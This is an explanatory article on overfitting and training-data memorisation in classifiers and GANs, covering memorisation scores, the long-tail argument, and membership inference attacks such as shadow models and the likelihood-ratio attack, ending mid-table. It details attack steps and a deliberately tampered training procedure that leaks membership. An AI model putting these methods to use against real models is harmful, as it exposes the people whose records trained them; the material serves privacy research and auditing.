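# Overfitting and training-data memorisation in GANs and classifiers, and what they mean for security

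## What overfitting, memorisation and membership inference mean

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a label, or a probability for each possible label, to an input such as a photograph or a medical record. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of models that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into new samples, and the discriminator estimates how likely a given sample is to be real. Both classifiers and GANs can overfit, which means they do better on their training examples than on new examples from the same source. A model has memorised a training example, at least in part, when its behaviour depends on that particular example.

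Memorisation matters for security once an outsider can detect it. Membership inference means deciding whether a given example was in a model's training set. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual example, in which someone who establishes that a patient's record helped to train a model associated with a certain disease learns that the patient probably has the disease. Membership inference is the simplest attack on training data, and researchers also use it to measure how much a model leaks.

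### Training a classifier

Training starts from a set of labelled examples and a neural network with adjustable parameters. For each input, the network outputs a probability for every class, and a loss function turns that output into a penalty. Cross-entropy, the most common loss function for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. The penalty is 0.01 for a probability of 99 per cent, 0.36 for 70 per cent and 4.6 for 1 per cent. Stochastic gradient descent computes how the loss on a small random batch of examples changes with each parameter, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch.

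Training lowers the average loss on the training set. The developer wants a low average loss on all the data the model will ever meet, but nobody can compute that, so the training loss is used in its place. The generalisation gap measures the difference between these two losses. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the expected loss on a fresh example minus the expected loss on a training example. If the loss counts errors, the gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

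In a typical case, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained an image network on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and took the standard precautions against overfitting. The network classified 92 per cent of test images and practically all of its training images correctly, a gap of 8 points.

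Accuracy can understate the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data. A network that assigns the correct class a probability of 99 per cent on training images and 70 per cent on new ones has the same accuracy on both, but its loss is more than thirty times higher on the new images. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, describe models of this kind, with a small accuracy gap and a large ratio of test loss to training loss. An attacker who can see the predicted probabilities can use this larger difference in loss.

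### Generator and discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a game between two networks over a single quantity:

min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real example, z is a vector of random numbers, G(z) is the sample the generator makes from z, and D outputs the probability that its input is real. The first term is large when D gives real examples a high probability, and the second is large when D gives generated samples a low probability. Training alternates between updating the discriminator's parameters to raise the quantity on a batch of real and generated samples and updating the generator's parameters to lower it on a new batch of generated samples.

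For a fixed generator there is a best possible discriminator. At any point x, let a be the probability of x under the real data and b its probability under the generator. The discriminator's output y at that point contributes a log y + b log(1 − y), and setting the derivative to zero gives y = a/(a + b). In the usual notation:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

Suppose only two images exist, A and B. A makes up 80 per cent of the real data and B 20 per cent, while the generator produces A 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent. The ideal discriminator outputs 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds, for A and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or a quarter, for B. The value of the game is then about −1.21 (with natural logarithms). The generator can lower this value by producing A more often. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the value reaches its minimum of −log 4, about −1.39, only when the generated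 distribution equals the real one. The discriminator then outputs one half for both images.

All of this assumes that the discriminator knows the true distribution, but it has only the training set. In a modified example, real data and the generator both yield A and B equally often, but the training set happens to contain a single image, A. The right output is now one half for both images. A discriminator fitted perfectly to that training set outputs 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, for A and zero for B, so its scores reveal which image was in the set. The generator now does better by producing more of A, and the optimum of the game on this training set is for it to produce only A. Goodfellow and colleagues alternate the discriminator and generator updates partly because optimising the discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would make it overfit.

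The discriminator is an ordinary classifier with two classes, and it trains directly on the real data. The generator never receives a real example. It learns about the data only through gradients from the discriminator, which indicate how to change a sample so that it scores as more real. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this might be a statistical advantage, because no part of a training input goes directly into the generator's parameters. But gradients from an overfitted discriminator can still lead the generator to the training examples, as the one-image example shows.

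Whether GANs memorise is therefore two questions: whether the discriminator responds differently to its training examples than to other real ones, and whether the generator's samples depend on particular training examples. The answers may differ, and an attacker may be able to access only one of the two networks.

Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many steps, have displaced GANs as the main image generators, but these questions still matter in practice because many systems still use adversarial training. Diffusion models are slow to run, and *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) describes distilling them into GANs as a common remedy. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, report that many of the best one-step and few-step generators still rely on adversarial training for their final refinement. Adversarial losses mostly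 supplement a heavier objective, but Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, trained one-step versions of large text-to-image models with an adversarial objective alone. According to Shu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Prior GANs*, adversarial training is also standard for the decoders that turn a diffusion model's compressed representation into pixels. In audio, *MelShield* (2026) counts GANs among the dominant kinds of vocoder, the component that produces the waveform in text-to-speech systems, and *Do Neural Codecs Generalize?* (2026) describes neural audio codecs that train on both a reconstruction loss and a GAN loss. A reconstruction loss compares the output directly with a real recording or image, so the generating network in such systems does not learn about the data only through a discriminator. Findings about stand-alone GANs therefore apply to these systems with some uncertainty.

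### Three observable forms of memorisation

One form of memorisation is learning the label of a particular training example. If someone labels a photograph of a dog "truck" and the trained classifier predicts "truck" for that photograph, it can hardly have inferred the label from the other dogs. Networks can fit whole datasets of random labels this way. Memorisation is harder to identify when the labels are correct, because the classifier might have predicted the right label without training on that example.

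Another form is a raised score, meaning that the model is more confident about its training examples than about comparable new ones, whether or not any label changes. In an ordinary classifier, the score is the probability of the correct class. In a GAN, it is the discriminator's output, D(x), and nearly all the information is in this score because every real image has the same correct label, "real". *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (Shateri, Messina and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual measure, which is the average of D(x), or of its logarithm, over training examples minus the same average over held-out real examples.

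The last form, a near-duplicate sample, applies to the generator. A generated image can be close to a training image without being a copy, since real photographs of the same kind of thing also resemble each other. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) therefore defines copying by comparing generated samples with fresh real examples, using the distance from each to its nearest training example. The generator is copying in a region of the data if, more than half the time, a generated sample there is closer to its nearest training example than a fresh real example is. This definition needs a distance that reflects what people would call similarity, and choosing one for images requires judgement.

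These forms can occur separately. A discriminator may score its training images far above other real images even when the generator produces nothing that resembles any one of them, so the higher scores do not show that the generator has copied training images.

### What a held-out test set can show

A classifier that only stored its training examples and their labels would have no basis for labelling a new input. Its test accuracy would fall to the level of guessing, and the gap between training and test accuracy would reveal the memorisation. A discriminator can be checked the same way, by comparing its scores on training images with its scores on real images that it did not train on.

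Overfitting in a generator can't be measured by counting wrong answers, because a generator turns random numbers into samples and has no correct output for each input. Some generative models assign a probability to every possible image, so one can compare the probabilities of training and held-out images. Meehan and colleagues point out that GANs don't provide these probabilities, so overfitting has to be judged from the samples alone. The common measures of sample quality compare generated images with real ones in aggregate. A generator that reproduces its training images scores well on them, because those images are themselves a sample of real images.

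Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, compared a GAN with a copier, a "model" that only returned training images. On the Inception Score, where higher is better, the copier got 11.3 and the GAN 6.49. On the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and where lower is better, the copier got 0.51 against the training set and the GAN 38.6. The copier still scored better against held-out test images, with 5.63 to the GAN's 38.6.

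They attribute this to sample size. If a measure needs only a modest number of generated images, a generator that has stored a much larger number will seldom repeat itself within that sample, and the measure cannot distinguish it from one that has learnt the whole distribution. Comparing against test images instead of training images does not fix this, but a measure that uses a much larger generated sample can. Gulrajani and colleagues trained a separate network to tell generated images from real ones and used its success as the score, with lower values better. A copier has a limited stock of images, which such a network can learn to recognise. Against held-out test images the GAN scored 12.9 and the copier 14.7, so this measure ranked the GAN slightly ahead. The test of Meehan and colleagues instead uses the training set, checking whether the generated samples lie closer to it than the test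 images do.

### The membership inference game

Researchers define membership inference as a game, which Carlini and colleagues set out for classifiers. A challenger draws a training set from some source, trains a model on it and flips a coin to decide whether to pick an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker receives the example with its true label and must guess whether it came from the training set. To do so, the attacker may query the model and draw more data from the source. Without the model, no strategy can be right more than half the time on average, so any accuracy above that comes from information obtained from the model.

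The attacker's access matters a good deal. In Hu and colleagues' terms, a white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and learned parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which for a classifier may be all the class probabilities or just the winning label. Olagoke, Vadhan and Neel (2023) define black-box access differently for GANs in *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks*. Their attacker has samples from the generator, fresh data from the source and details of how the GAN was trained, but no access to the discriminator. The discriminator isn't needed to produce samples after training, and developers who share a GAN typically share only the generator. An attack that reads the discriminator's scores may show that the discriminator has memorised its data, but most outsiders couldn't carry it out.

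Most attacks compute a score for each example and label it a member if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members labelled as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members labelled as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting TPR against FPR over all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Yeom and colleagues also use the membership advantage, which is TPR minus FPR.

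Overfitting gives an attacker an advantage in this game. If the attacker answers "member" whenever the classifier labels the example correctly, the TPR is the training accuracy, the FPR is the test accuracy, and the advantage equals the generalisation gap. Against the CIFAR-10 network above, which has a gap of 8 points, this attacker would be right 54 per cent of the time.

For many years papers reported that sort of average accuracy, but Carlini and colleagues argue that it is the wrong measure. They imagine one attack that identifies a known 0.1 per cent of users with certainty and guesses on everyone else, and another that is right 50.05 per cent of the time on every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker, because it fully exposes some people.

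The problem also occurs in practice. A simple attack that answers "member" when the loss is low was correct about 60 per cent of the time on a CIFAR-10 network. Among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, which are the likeliest members by this test, it was correct only 48 per cent of the time. At an FPR of 0.1 per cent, its TPR was zero. It was good at recognising non-members, which does little harm to privacy. The AUC has a similar defect, since more than half of it comes from thresholds at which the attack wrongly labels over half of all non-members as members.

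A low FPR matters even more when members are rare. The game picks members and non-members with equal probability, but Jebreel and Sánchez argue that members are usually a small part of the population an attacker would search, and they test attacks with members at 10 per cent of candidates or fewer. If an attack has a TPR of 4 per cent at an FPR of 0.1 per cent, about 98 per cent of its "member" answers are correct when half the candidates are members, 82 per cent when one in ten is, and 29 per cent when one in a hundred is. An attack with a TPR of 40 per cent and an FPR of 20 per cent has about five times the advantage, but only 2 per cent of its "member" answers are correct when one candidate in a hundred is a member.

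TPR at a fixed low FPR has since become the usual measure, but it is normally averaged over many examples, which can hide much higher rates for individual examples. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Aerni and colleagues in which, at an FPR of 0.1 per cent, the average TPR was 4 per cent while the TPR for an individual example reached 99.9 per cent.

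## Classifiers that learn random labels and rare examples

A classifier can reach full training accuracy by learning what the images of a class have in common, by memorising each image's label, or by doing some of both. With correct labels, it is hard to tell which has happened. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, therefore gave every training image a random label, kept those labels fixed throughout training, and left the network and training settings unchanged. Nothing in an image then helps to predict its label, so the network can get the label right only by memorising it.

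### Fitting random labels

The experiment used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained without the usual precautions against overfitting.

| Network and dataset | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
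| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| One hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Test accuracy on random labels is necessarily at the level of guessing. Surprisingly, the networks still fitted the random labels in training, and this took only a small constant factor longer than training with true labels. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and did so sooner than they fitted real photographs with random labels, possibly because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of similar things do.

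Learning theory traditionally explained good test accuracy by a model's limited capacity. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is how well a type of model can fit random labels, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect fit). A standard theorem for two-class problems limits the error on new data to the training error plus this complexity plus a small term that depends on sample size. If the complexity is close to 1, as the experiments suggest, the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 100 per cent. The small Inception network has a generalisation gap of 14 points on true labels and 90 on random ones, with the same architecture, size and optimiser, so those three factors alone cannot explain the difference.

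Zhang and colleagues also proved that quite a small network, with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights, can produce any desired set of outputs for n examples of d numbers each. The first d weights project each example onto a line, where each has its own position. The next n weights are thresholds, one just before each position, and each hidden unit responds only to examples beyond its threshold. The first example on the line therefore activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so one can solve for the n output weights one at a time. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this comes to 102,352 weights, compared with about 1.65 million in the small Inception network.

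The usual precautions against overfitting did not reliably prevent memorisation. With dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18 per cent of its random labels. Weight decay did prevent AlexNet from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10. When only some of the labels were random, networks without these precautions still fitted the whole training set, and test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. The networks had learnt the real pattern from the correct labels and memorised the rest. This case is closest to ordinary practice because large datasets always contain some wrong labels.

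Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same random labels for CIFAR-10. The networks ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Networks trained on true labels largely agreed on both. So the random labels determined the networks' behaviour on the training images, but elsewhere it depended on the starting weights. Memorising twice as many randomly labelled images required networks roughly a third wider.

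### Shared patterns come before noise

A network that can memorise everything does not necessarily do so on real data. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network 100 times, each time for a single pass through the data with new starting weights and a new order. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others wrongly in nearly every run. On noise images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Pure memorisation should work equally well on any example, so consistently easy examples suggest that the network has learned patterns that many examples share. Results for real images with random labels fell in between, which suggests that the network used some shared patterns there too.

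Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. They also found that well-tuned dropout could make networks worse at fitting noise without reducing accuracy on real data, which they took as evidence that learning does not need memorisation. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, object that the regularised networks in those experiments still memorised a significant fraction of the random labels and still fitted the real training data almost perfectly. The experiments show that a network can learn without being able to memorise an entire dataset, but not whether it can learn without memorising the few hard examples in a real one.

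Studies also differ on whether a network stores memorised labels independently of each other. Arpit and colleagues found that a network of fixed size needed more passes through the data as the dataset grew, and that noise strengthened this effect, as if the examples competed for space. Attri and Guth found that a wide network needed fewer passes as the dataset grew. The curve they fitted for random labels gives about 59 passes to reach 95 per cent training accuracy on 3,125 images, and about 36 on 50,000. They have no explanation for this yet. The two studies used different networks and datasets, and in Attri and Guth's experiments the reduction in passes disappeared for large sets of noise images when the batch size grew with the dataset.

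### Scoring memorisation one example at a time

Random labels reveal memorisation by the whole network. To find it in a dataset with mostly correct labels, Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a score for each training example. Let S be the training set, A the training procedure and (x_i, y_i) the i-th example with its label:

mem(A, S, i) = P[h(x_i) = y_i | h trained on S] − P[h(x_i) = y_i | h trained on S without example i]

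The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights, so the score describes a training procedure and a dataset rather than a single trained network.

Suppose a developer trains 100 networks on a set of animal and vehicle photographs, and another 100 on the same set with one photograph left out. If the missing photograph is an ordinary labrador labelled "dog", 100 of the first group and 98 of the second answer "dog", so the score is 1.00 − 0.98 = 0.02. If it is a labrador wrongly labelled "truck", 97 of the first group but only 1 of the second answer "truck", for a score of 0.96. If it is a correctly labelled hairless dog, 99 and 35 might answer "dog", for a score of 0.64. The networks in the first group have largely memorised both the mislabelled labrador and the hairless dog, but only the hairless dog can help them classify new photographs.

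The score's average over the training set and over possible datasets equals the expected generalisation gap. The CIFAR-10 network of Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 training images and a gap of 8 percentage points, so its scores would sum to about 2,000, the same total as if it had fully memorised 2,000 labels and none of the others.

However, a low score does not rule out memorisation. If the dataset held two nearly identical photographs of the hairless dog, a network trained without one would still learn from the other, so both would score close to zero. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and argues that the score really measures how well the network generalises to an example from the rest of the data. The score also registers only changes of label, so it misses examples where training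 raises the network's confidence without changing the label it predicts.

### Why rare subtypes may require memorisation

Feldman used the score to argue that accurate classifiers sometimes have to memorise, even when this means memorising useless examples too. He treats each class as a mixture of subtypes. The class "bird", for example, includes many species, seen from various angles and in various surroundings. A few of these combinations are common, but many are rare. He assumes that a classifier cannot do well on a subtype until it has seen at least one example of it, and that fitting this example tends to make the classifier right about the rest of the subtype.

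With n training examples, some subtypes will appear exactly once. One of these examples may come from a subtype that makes up around 1/n of all data, in which case memorising its label improves accuracy on new data by something like 1/n. Or it may be an outlier that will hardly ever recur, in which case memorising it gains almost nothing. The training procedure cannot distinguish these cases when it has only one example. Since memorising an outlier does little harm and ignoring a useful example reduces accuracy more, the best policy is to memorise both.

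In the simplest version of the model, where all labels are correct, the cost of doing otherwise is:

error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (expected number of single examples not fitted)

Here τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)], where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subtype. The probability that a subtype of frequency α appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ is the average frequency of the subtypes that appear once. If subtypes with frequencies of order 1/n make up little of the data, τ is negligible and so is the benefit of memorising.

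Feldman gives a numerical case with 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, in which the frequency of the i-th most common subtype is proportional to 1/i (a Zipf distribution). About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only one of their subtype, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15 per cent, and a procedure that fits none of these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

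The same reasoning covers some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its subtype and its label is more likely right than wrong, a good procedure will memorise the label, even though it will sometimes be wrong. But memorising the label of a labrador labelled "truck" can only do harm, because the other labradors show what the label should be.

The argument assumes that the data has a long tail of distinct subtypes and that networks treat each subtype as a unit. Both assumptions are plausible for photographs, but the subtypes depend on how a network represents images and may not match any category a person would name, so nobody can count them directly.

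### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang looked for the consequences in real datasets. Computing the score exactly would take millions of training runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), each on a random 70 per cent of the training set. Each example was therefore missing from the training data of about 30 per cent of the networks, and they estimated its score by comparing these networks with the rest. They used the same runs to estimate the influence of each training example on each test example, which is how much including the training example changes the probability of classifying the test example correctly.

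About 32 per cent of ImageNet's training examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random examples lowered it by about 2.6 points. The highest-scoring examples were a mix of unusual pictures, ambiguous pictures and labelling errors. Even with this mix, the high-scoring examples contributed more to accuracy than a random sample did, which supports Feldman's argument, though the difference is only about 0.8 points.

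The influence estimates are more direct evidence. If single examples of rare subtypes matter, some test images should depend on one particular training image. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class. On ImageNet they found 1,641 pairs involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9 per cent of the test set, and 1,298 of these test images depended on only one training image. On CIFAR-100 the pairs involved 8.9 per cent of the test set. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered CIFAR-100 test accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. Nearly all of this loss came from the test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72 to 45 per cent.

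Some of the effect comes from how people assembled the datasets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, and CIFAR-100 has many of these. Memorising a picture is bound to help when the test set contains almost the same one. But more than 80 per cent of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs mostly showed similar-looking objects from different sources.

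Removing an image from the training data stops the network from memorising it, but also from learning any general features from it. A cleaner test would leave the training data unchanged and suppress only the memorisation.

### How far the need for memorisation extends

Becker and colleagues assigned each training image an extra random label and attached a small classifier, or head, to the network's last internal layer. They trained the head to predict the random labels and the rest of the network to predict only the true ones. On ImageNet the head reached about 70 per cent accuracy, so the internal representation learned from the true labels alone held enough detail to identify individual images. They then added a penalty that changed the representation to make the head fail.

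The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points to 68.5 per cent but lowered it on CIFAR-100. The difference seems to come from the amount of data. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class and CIFAR-100 has 500, and the penalty also stopped helping on ImageNet when the network was trained on smaller parts of it. On a version of ImageNet with deliberately rare classes, the penalised network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Near-duplicates between training and test images explain part of the loss on CIFAR-100, but they can't explain this pattern within ImageNet.

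The ImageNet result is evidence against the claim that memorisation always helps, but it doesn't show that a network does better without any memorisation. The penalty acted on the last layer, and heads on some of the earlier layers predicted the random labels better than before, so some of the memorisation had moved to earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues penalised all twelve layers, test accuracy did not improve, and the accuracy of a simple membership attack only fell from 64 to 62 per cent.

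Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) proved a result that supports the same conclusion in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. They measure memorisation in bits, as the information a model holds about its training examples beyond what those examples reveal about the source. The task is to tell members of one cluster from background data, given n examples of the cluster with d numbers each. For clusters with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, any reasonably accurate procedure must memorise on the order of d/n bits. With 10,000 numbers per example, this is on the order of 10,000 bits for one example and 1,000 for ten. For another kind of cluster, in which members share fixed values at certain positions, each further example cuts the requirement to about a quarter of its previous level. These clusters are idealised, but the proof quantifies how much memorisation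 is required. Some is unavoidable for subtypes with one or two examples, and collecting more examples reduces the amount.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features, a benefit that Feldman's original argument did not cover.

This matters for privacy because the records a classifier most needs to memorise belong to people who resemble few others in the data. Feldman and Zhang infer that any technique that limits memorisation will reduce accuracy most for under-represented groups.

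### The score in generative models

A generative model predicts no label, so Feldman's score doesn't apply to it directly. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, replaced the probability of a correct label with the probability the model assigns to the example itself:

M_i = log P(x_i | model trained on S) − log P(x_i | model trained on S without example i)

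A score of 0 means that training on the example doesn't change its probability, and a score of 10 means that training on it makes it e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. To reduce computation, the researchers split the data into ten parts, trained ten models, each leaving out a different part, and repeated this ten times with new splits.

They measured the score on variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a short code and learn to reconstruct the image from it. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and photographs of celebrities' faces (CelebA). They did not measure the score on GANs, which do not provide the probabilities required by the formula.

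On CIFAR-10 the scores ran from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97. Some of the images with the highest scores looked odd, but others looked ordinary. On CelebA, more than half of the images in the top 5 per cent of scores had an unremarkable probability once they were in the training set, so a developer couldn't find them by looking for images with low probabilities.

High scores also occurred without visible overfitting. With a low learning rate on MNIST, there was no gap between the training and test losses, yet one image had a score of about 80. Its log probability was −178 when it was left out of the training set and −97 when it was included, which is about average for images of that digit. The gap is an average over all examples, so it can stay small while a few of them score very high. With a higher learning rate, large scores appeared before the gap did, so stopping training at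 the first sign of a gap would not have prevented them.

The scores also correlated only weakly with the common check of whether generated samples lie close to training images. Van den Burg and Williams recommend their score for judging individual examples, but add that its values may not be comparable between datasets and that nobody has settled what counts as high. Because the score measures a change in probability, a high value doesn't mean that the model will generate the image.

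Diffusion models may reproduce typical training examples first, whereas in classifiers the unusual examples have high memorisation scores. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, trained diffusion models on 20,000 distinct artificial strings from a grammar that allows more than six billion. The models reproduced strings made up of common parts before they reproduced rare strings. Image models showed the same preference. If GAN generators behave like these diffusion models, typical training images would be most at risk of reproduction, and removing duplicates from the training set would not be enough to protect them.

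## Identifying a classifier's training examples

Classifiers tend to be more confident about their training examples than about new ones. But an attacker who sees a probability of 97 per cent for some record doesn't know whether the classifier would have been just as confident without training on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced shadow models to deal with this. The attacker trains these models to imitate the target and chooses their training data, so the attacker can see how their outputs differ between examples they were trained on and examples they weren't.

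### Shadow models

The attacker first gathers data similar to the target's training data and trains several shadow models on parts of it, if possible with the same algorithm or online service as the target. The attacker then runs each shadow model on its own training examples and on other examples, and marks each output "in" or "out" accordingly. Next, the attacker trains an attack model on these marked outputs. This second classifier takes the class probabilities and the true label of an example and estimates the probability that the example was in the training set. Finally, the attacker submits the candidate record to the target and passes the output to the attack model.

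An attacker without similar data can synthesise some. The attacker starts from a random record and alters it repeatedly, keeping each change that does not lower the target's probability for a chosen class. The attacker then trains the shadow models on records that the target assigns to that class with high confidence.

Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on Google and Amazon services that trained models on customers' data without revealing the algorithm. For models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94 per cent against Google's models and 74 per cent against Amazon's. When the shadow models were trained on synthetic data, accuracy against Google's models was still 90 per cent. On hospital discharge records from Texas, where membership is itself sensitive, accuracy was above 70 per cent.

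*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) notes that a single threshold on the model's confidence is nearly as accurate as a neural network trained on shadow outputs. When Carlini and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, the shadow-model attack was right 59.6 per cent of the time, hardly more often than the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the shadow-model attack found only 0.3 per cent of the training examples.

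### Overfitting is sufficient but not necessary

Yeom and colleagues proved that a generalisation gap always gives an attacker an advantage, provided that the loss cannot exceed some maximum B. Their attacker computes the target's loss on the candidate and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B. On average, the attacker therefore gives this answer with probability (mean training loss)/B for members and (mean loss on new data)/B for non-members. The difference is the membership advantage:

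advantage = generalisation gap / B

Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.1 on training examples and 0.3 on new ones. The attacker then labels 90 per cent of members and 70 per cent of non-members as members, an advantage of 20 percentage points. If the loss counts errors, B is 1 and the advantage equals the accuracy gap. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so the theorem applies to it only if the attacker caps the loss. The theorem describes one crude attack, and a better attack may achieve a larger advantage from the same gap.

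Training examples can be identified even without overfitting, as Yeom and colleagues proved by designing a dishonest training procedure. For every training example, the procedure uses a secret key to compute a scrambled input and an arbitrary label, and adds this pair to the training set. An accomplice who holds the key can test any record by computing its pair and checking whether the model gives the scrambled input the matching label. If this is repeated with five keys and there are ten classes, a non-member passes all five checks by chance about once in 100,000 times. The scrambled inputs practically never occur in real data, so the generalisation gap barely changes, yet the accomplice can identify nearly every member. Image networks that the researchers trained this way lost very little accuracy.

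This example requires a malicious developer or software supplier, but the accuracy gap can also be a misleading measure of vulnerability when nobody tampers with training. Carlini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of various designs and found that some with identical gaps differed in vulnerability by a factor of 100. Networks with larger gaps were generally more vulnerable, but so were networks with higher test accuracy.

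### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single threshold treats all examples alike. A low loss on an easy image tells the attacker nothing, because the network would have classified it confidently anyway, while the same loss on a difficult image is suspicious. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, observe that calibrating the threshold to each example greatly improves membership inference. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues does this with shadow models, in four steps:

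1. Train many shadow models on random samples from the source, half of them with the candidate example and half without it.
2. Take the probability p that each shadow model gives the candidate's correct class, and convert it to a score, log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit a Gaussian (a bell curve) to the scores from each half, which gives a mean and variance with the candidate (μ_in, σ_in²) and without it (μ_out, σ_out²).
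4. Query the target, convert its probability to a score s in the same way, and compute the ratio

Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out²)

Here N(s; μ, σ²) is the height of the bell curve at s. The attacker answers "member" if Λ exceeds a threshold.

LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, comparing the likelihood ratio of the two hypotheses with a threshold gives the highest TPR of any test with a given FPR. The exact ratio would require the probability of obtaining the whole trained network under each hypothesis, which nobody can compute, so LiRA replaces the network with its score on the one candidate.

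The conversion in step 2 is necessary because probabilities crowd together near 0 and 1, where a bell curve fits badly. The function log(p/(1 − p)) spreads them out, giving 0 for a probability of 50 per cent, 4.6 for 99 per cent and 6.9 for 99.9 per cent. The fitted curves also let the attacker estimate very low false positive rates. Without them, the attacker would have to count the shadow models whose scores exceed a given value, and 256 models are too few to measure rates below about 0.4 per cent.

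The following invented figures are for an ordinary labrador and a hairless dog, both correctly labelled.

| | Ordinary labrador | Hairless dog |
|---|---|---|
| Scores without the photograph (mean, standard deviation) | 5.0, 1.0 | −1.0, 1.5 |
| Scores with the photograph (mean, standard deviation) | 5.3, 1.0 | 4.5, 1.0 |
| Target's probability for "dog" | 99.5% | 98% |
| Target's score s | 5.29 | 3.89 |
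| Ratio Λ | 1.04 | about 250 |

The target's loss is lower on the labrador, so an attack with a single threshold would rank the labrador as more likely to be a training example. LiRA ranks the hairless dog as more likely, because its score is about 250 times as probable if the target trained on its photograph, while the labrador's score is about equally probable either way. Unlike Feldman's memorisation score, which also compares models trained with and without an example, LiRA detects a rise in confidence even when the predicted label stays the same.

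The attacker does not need new shadow models for every candidate. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 models on random halves of the data, so that each image was in the training set of 128 of them, and used the same models for all images. They measured how much each part of the attack contributes on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all images | 0.0% |
| Separate threshold for each image | 1.7% |
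| With the log(p/(1 − p)) conversion | 1.9% |
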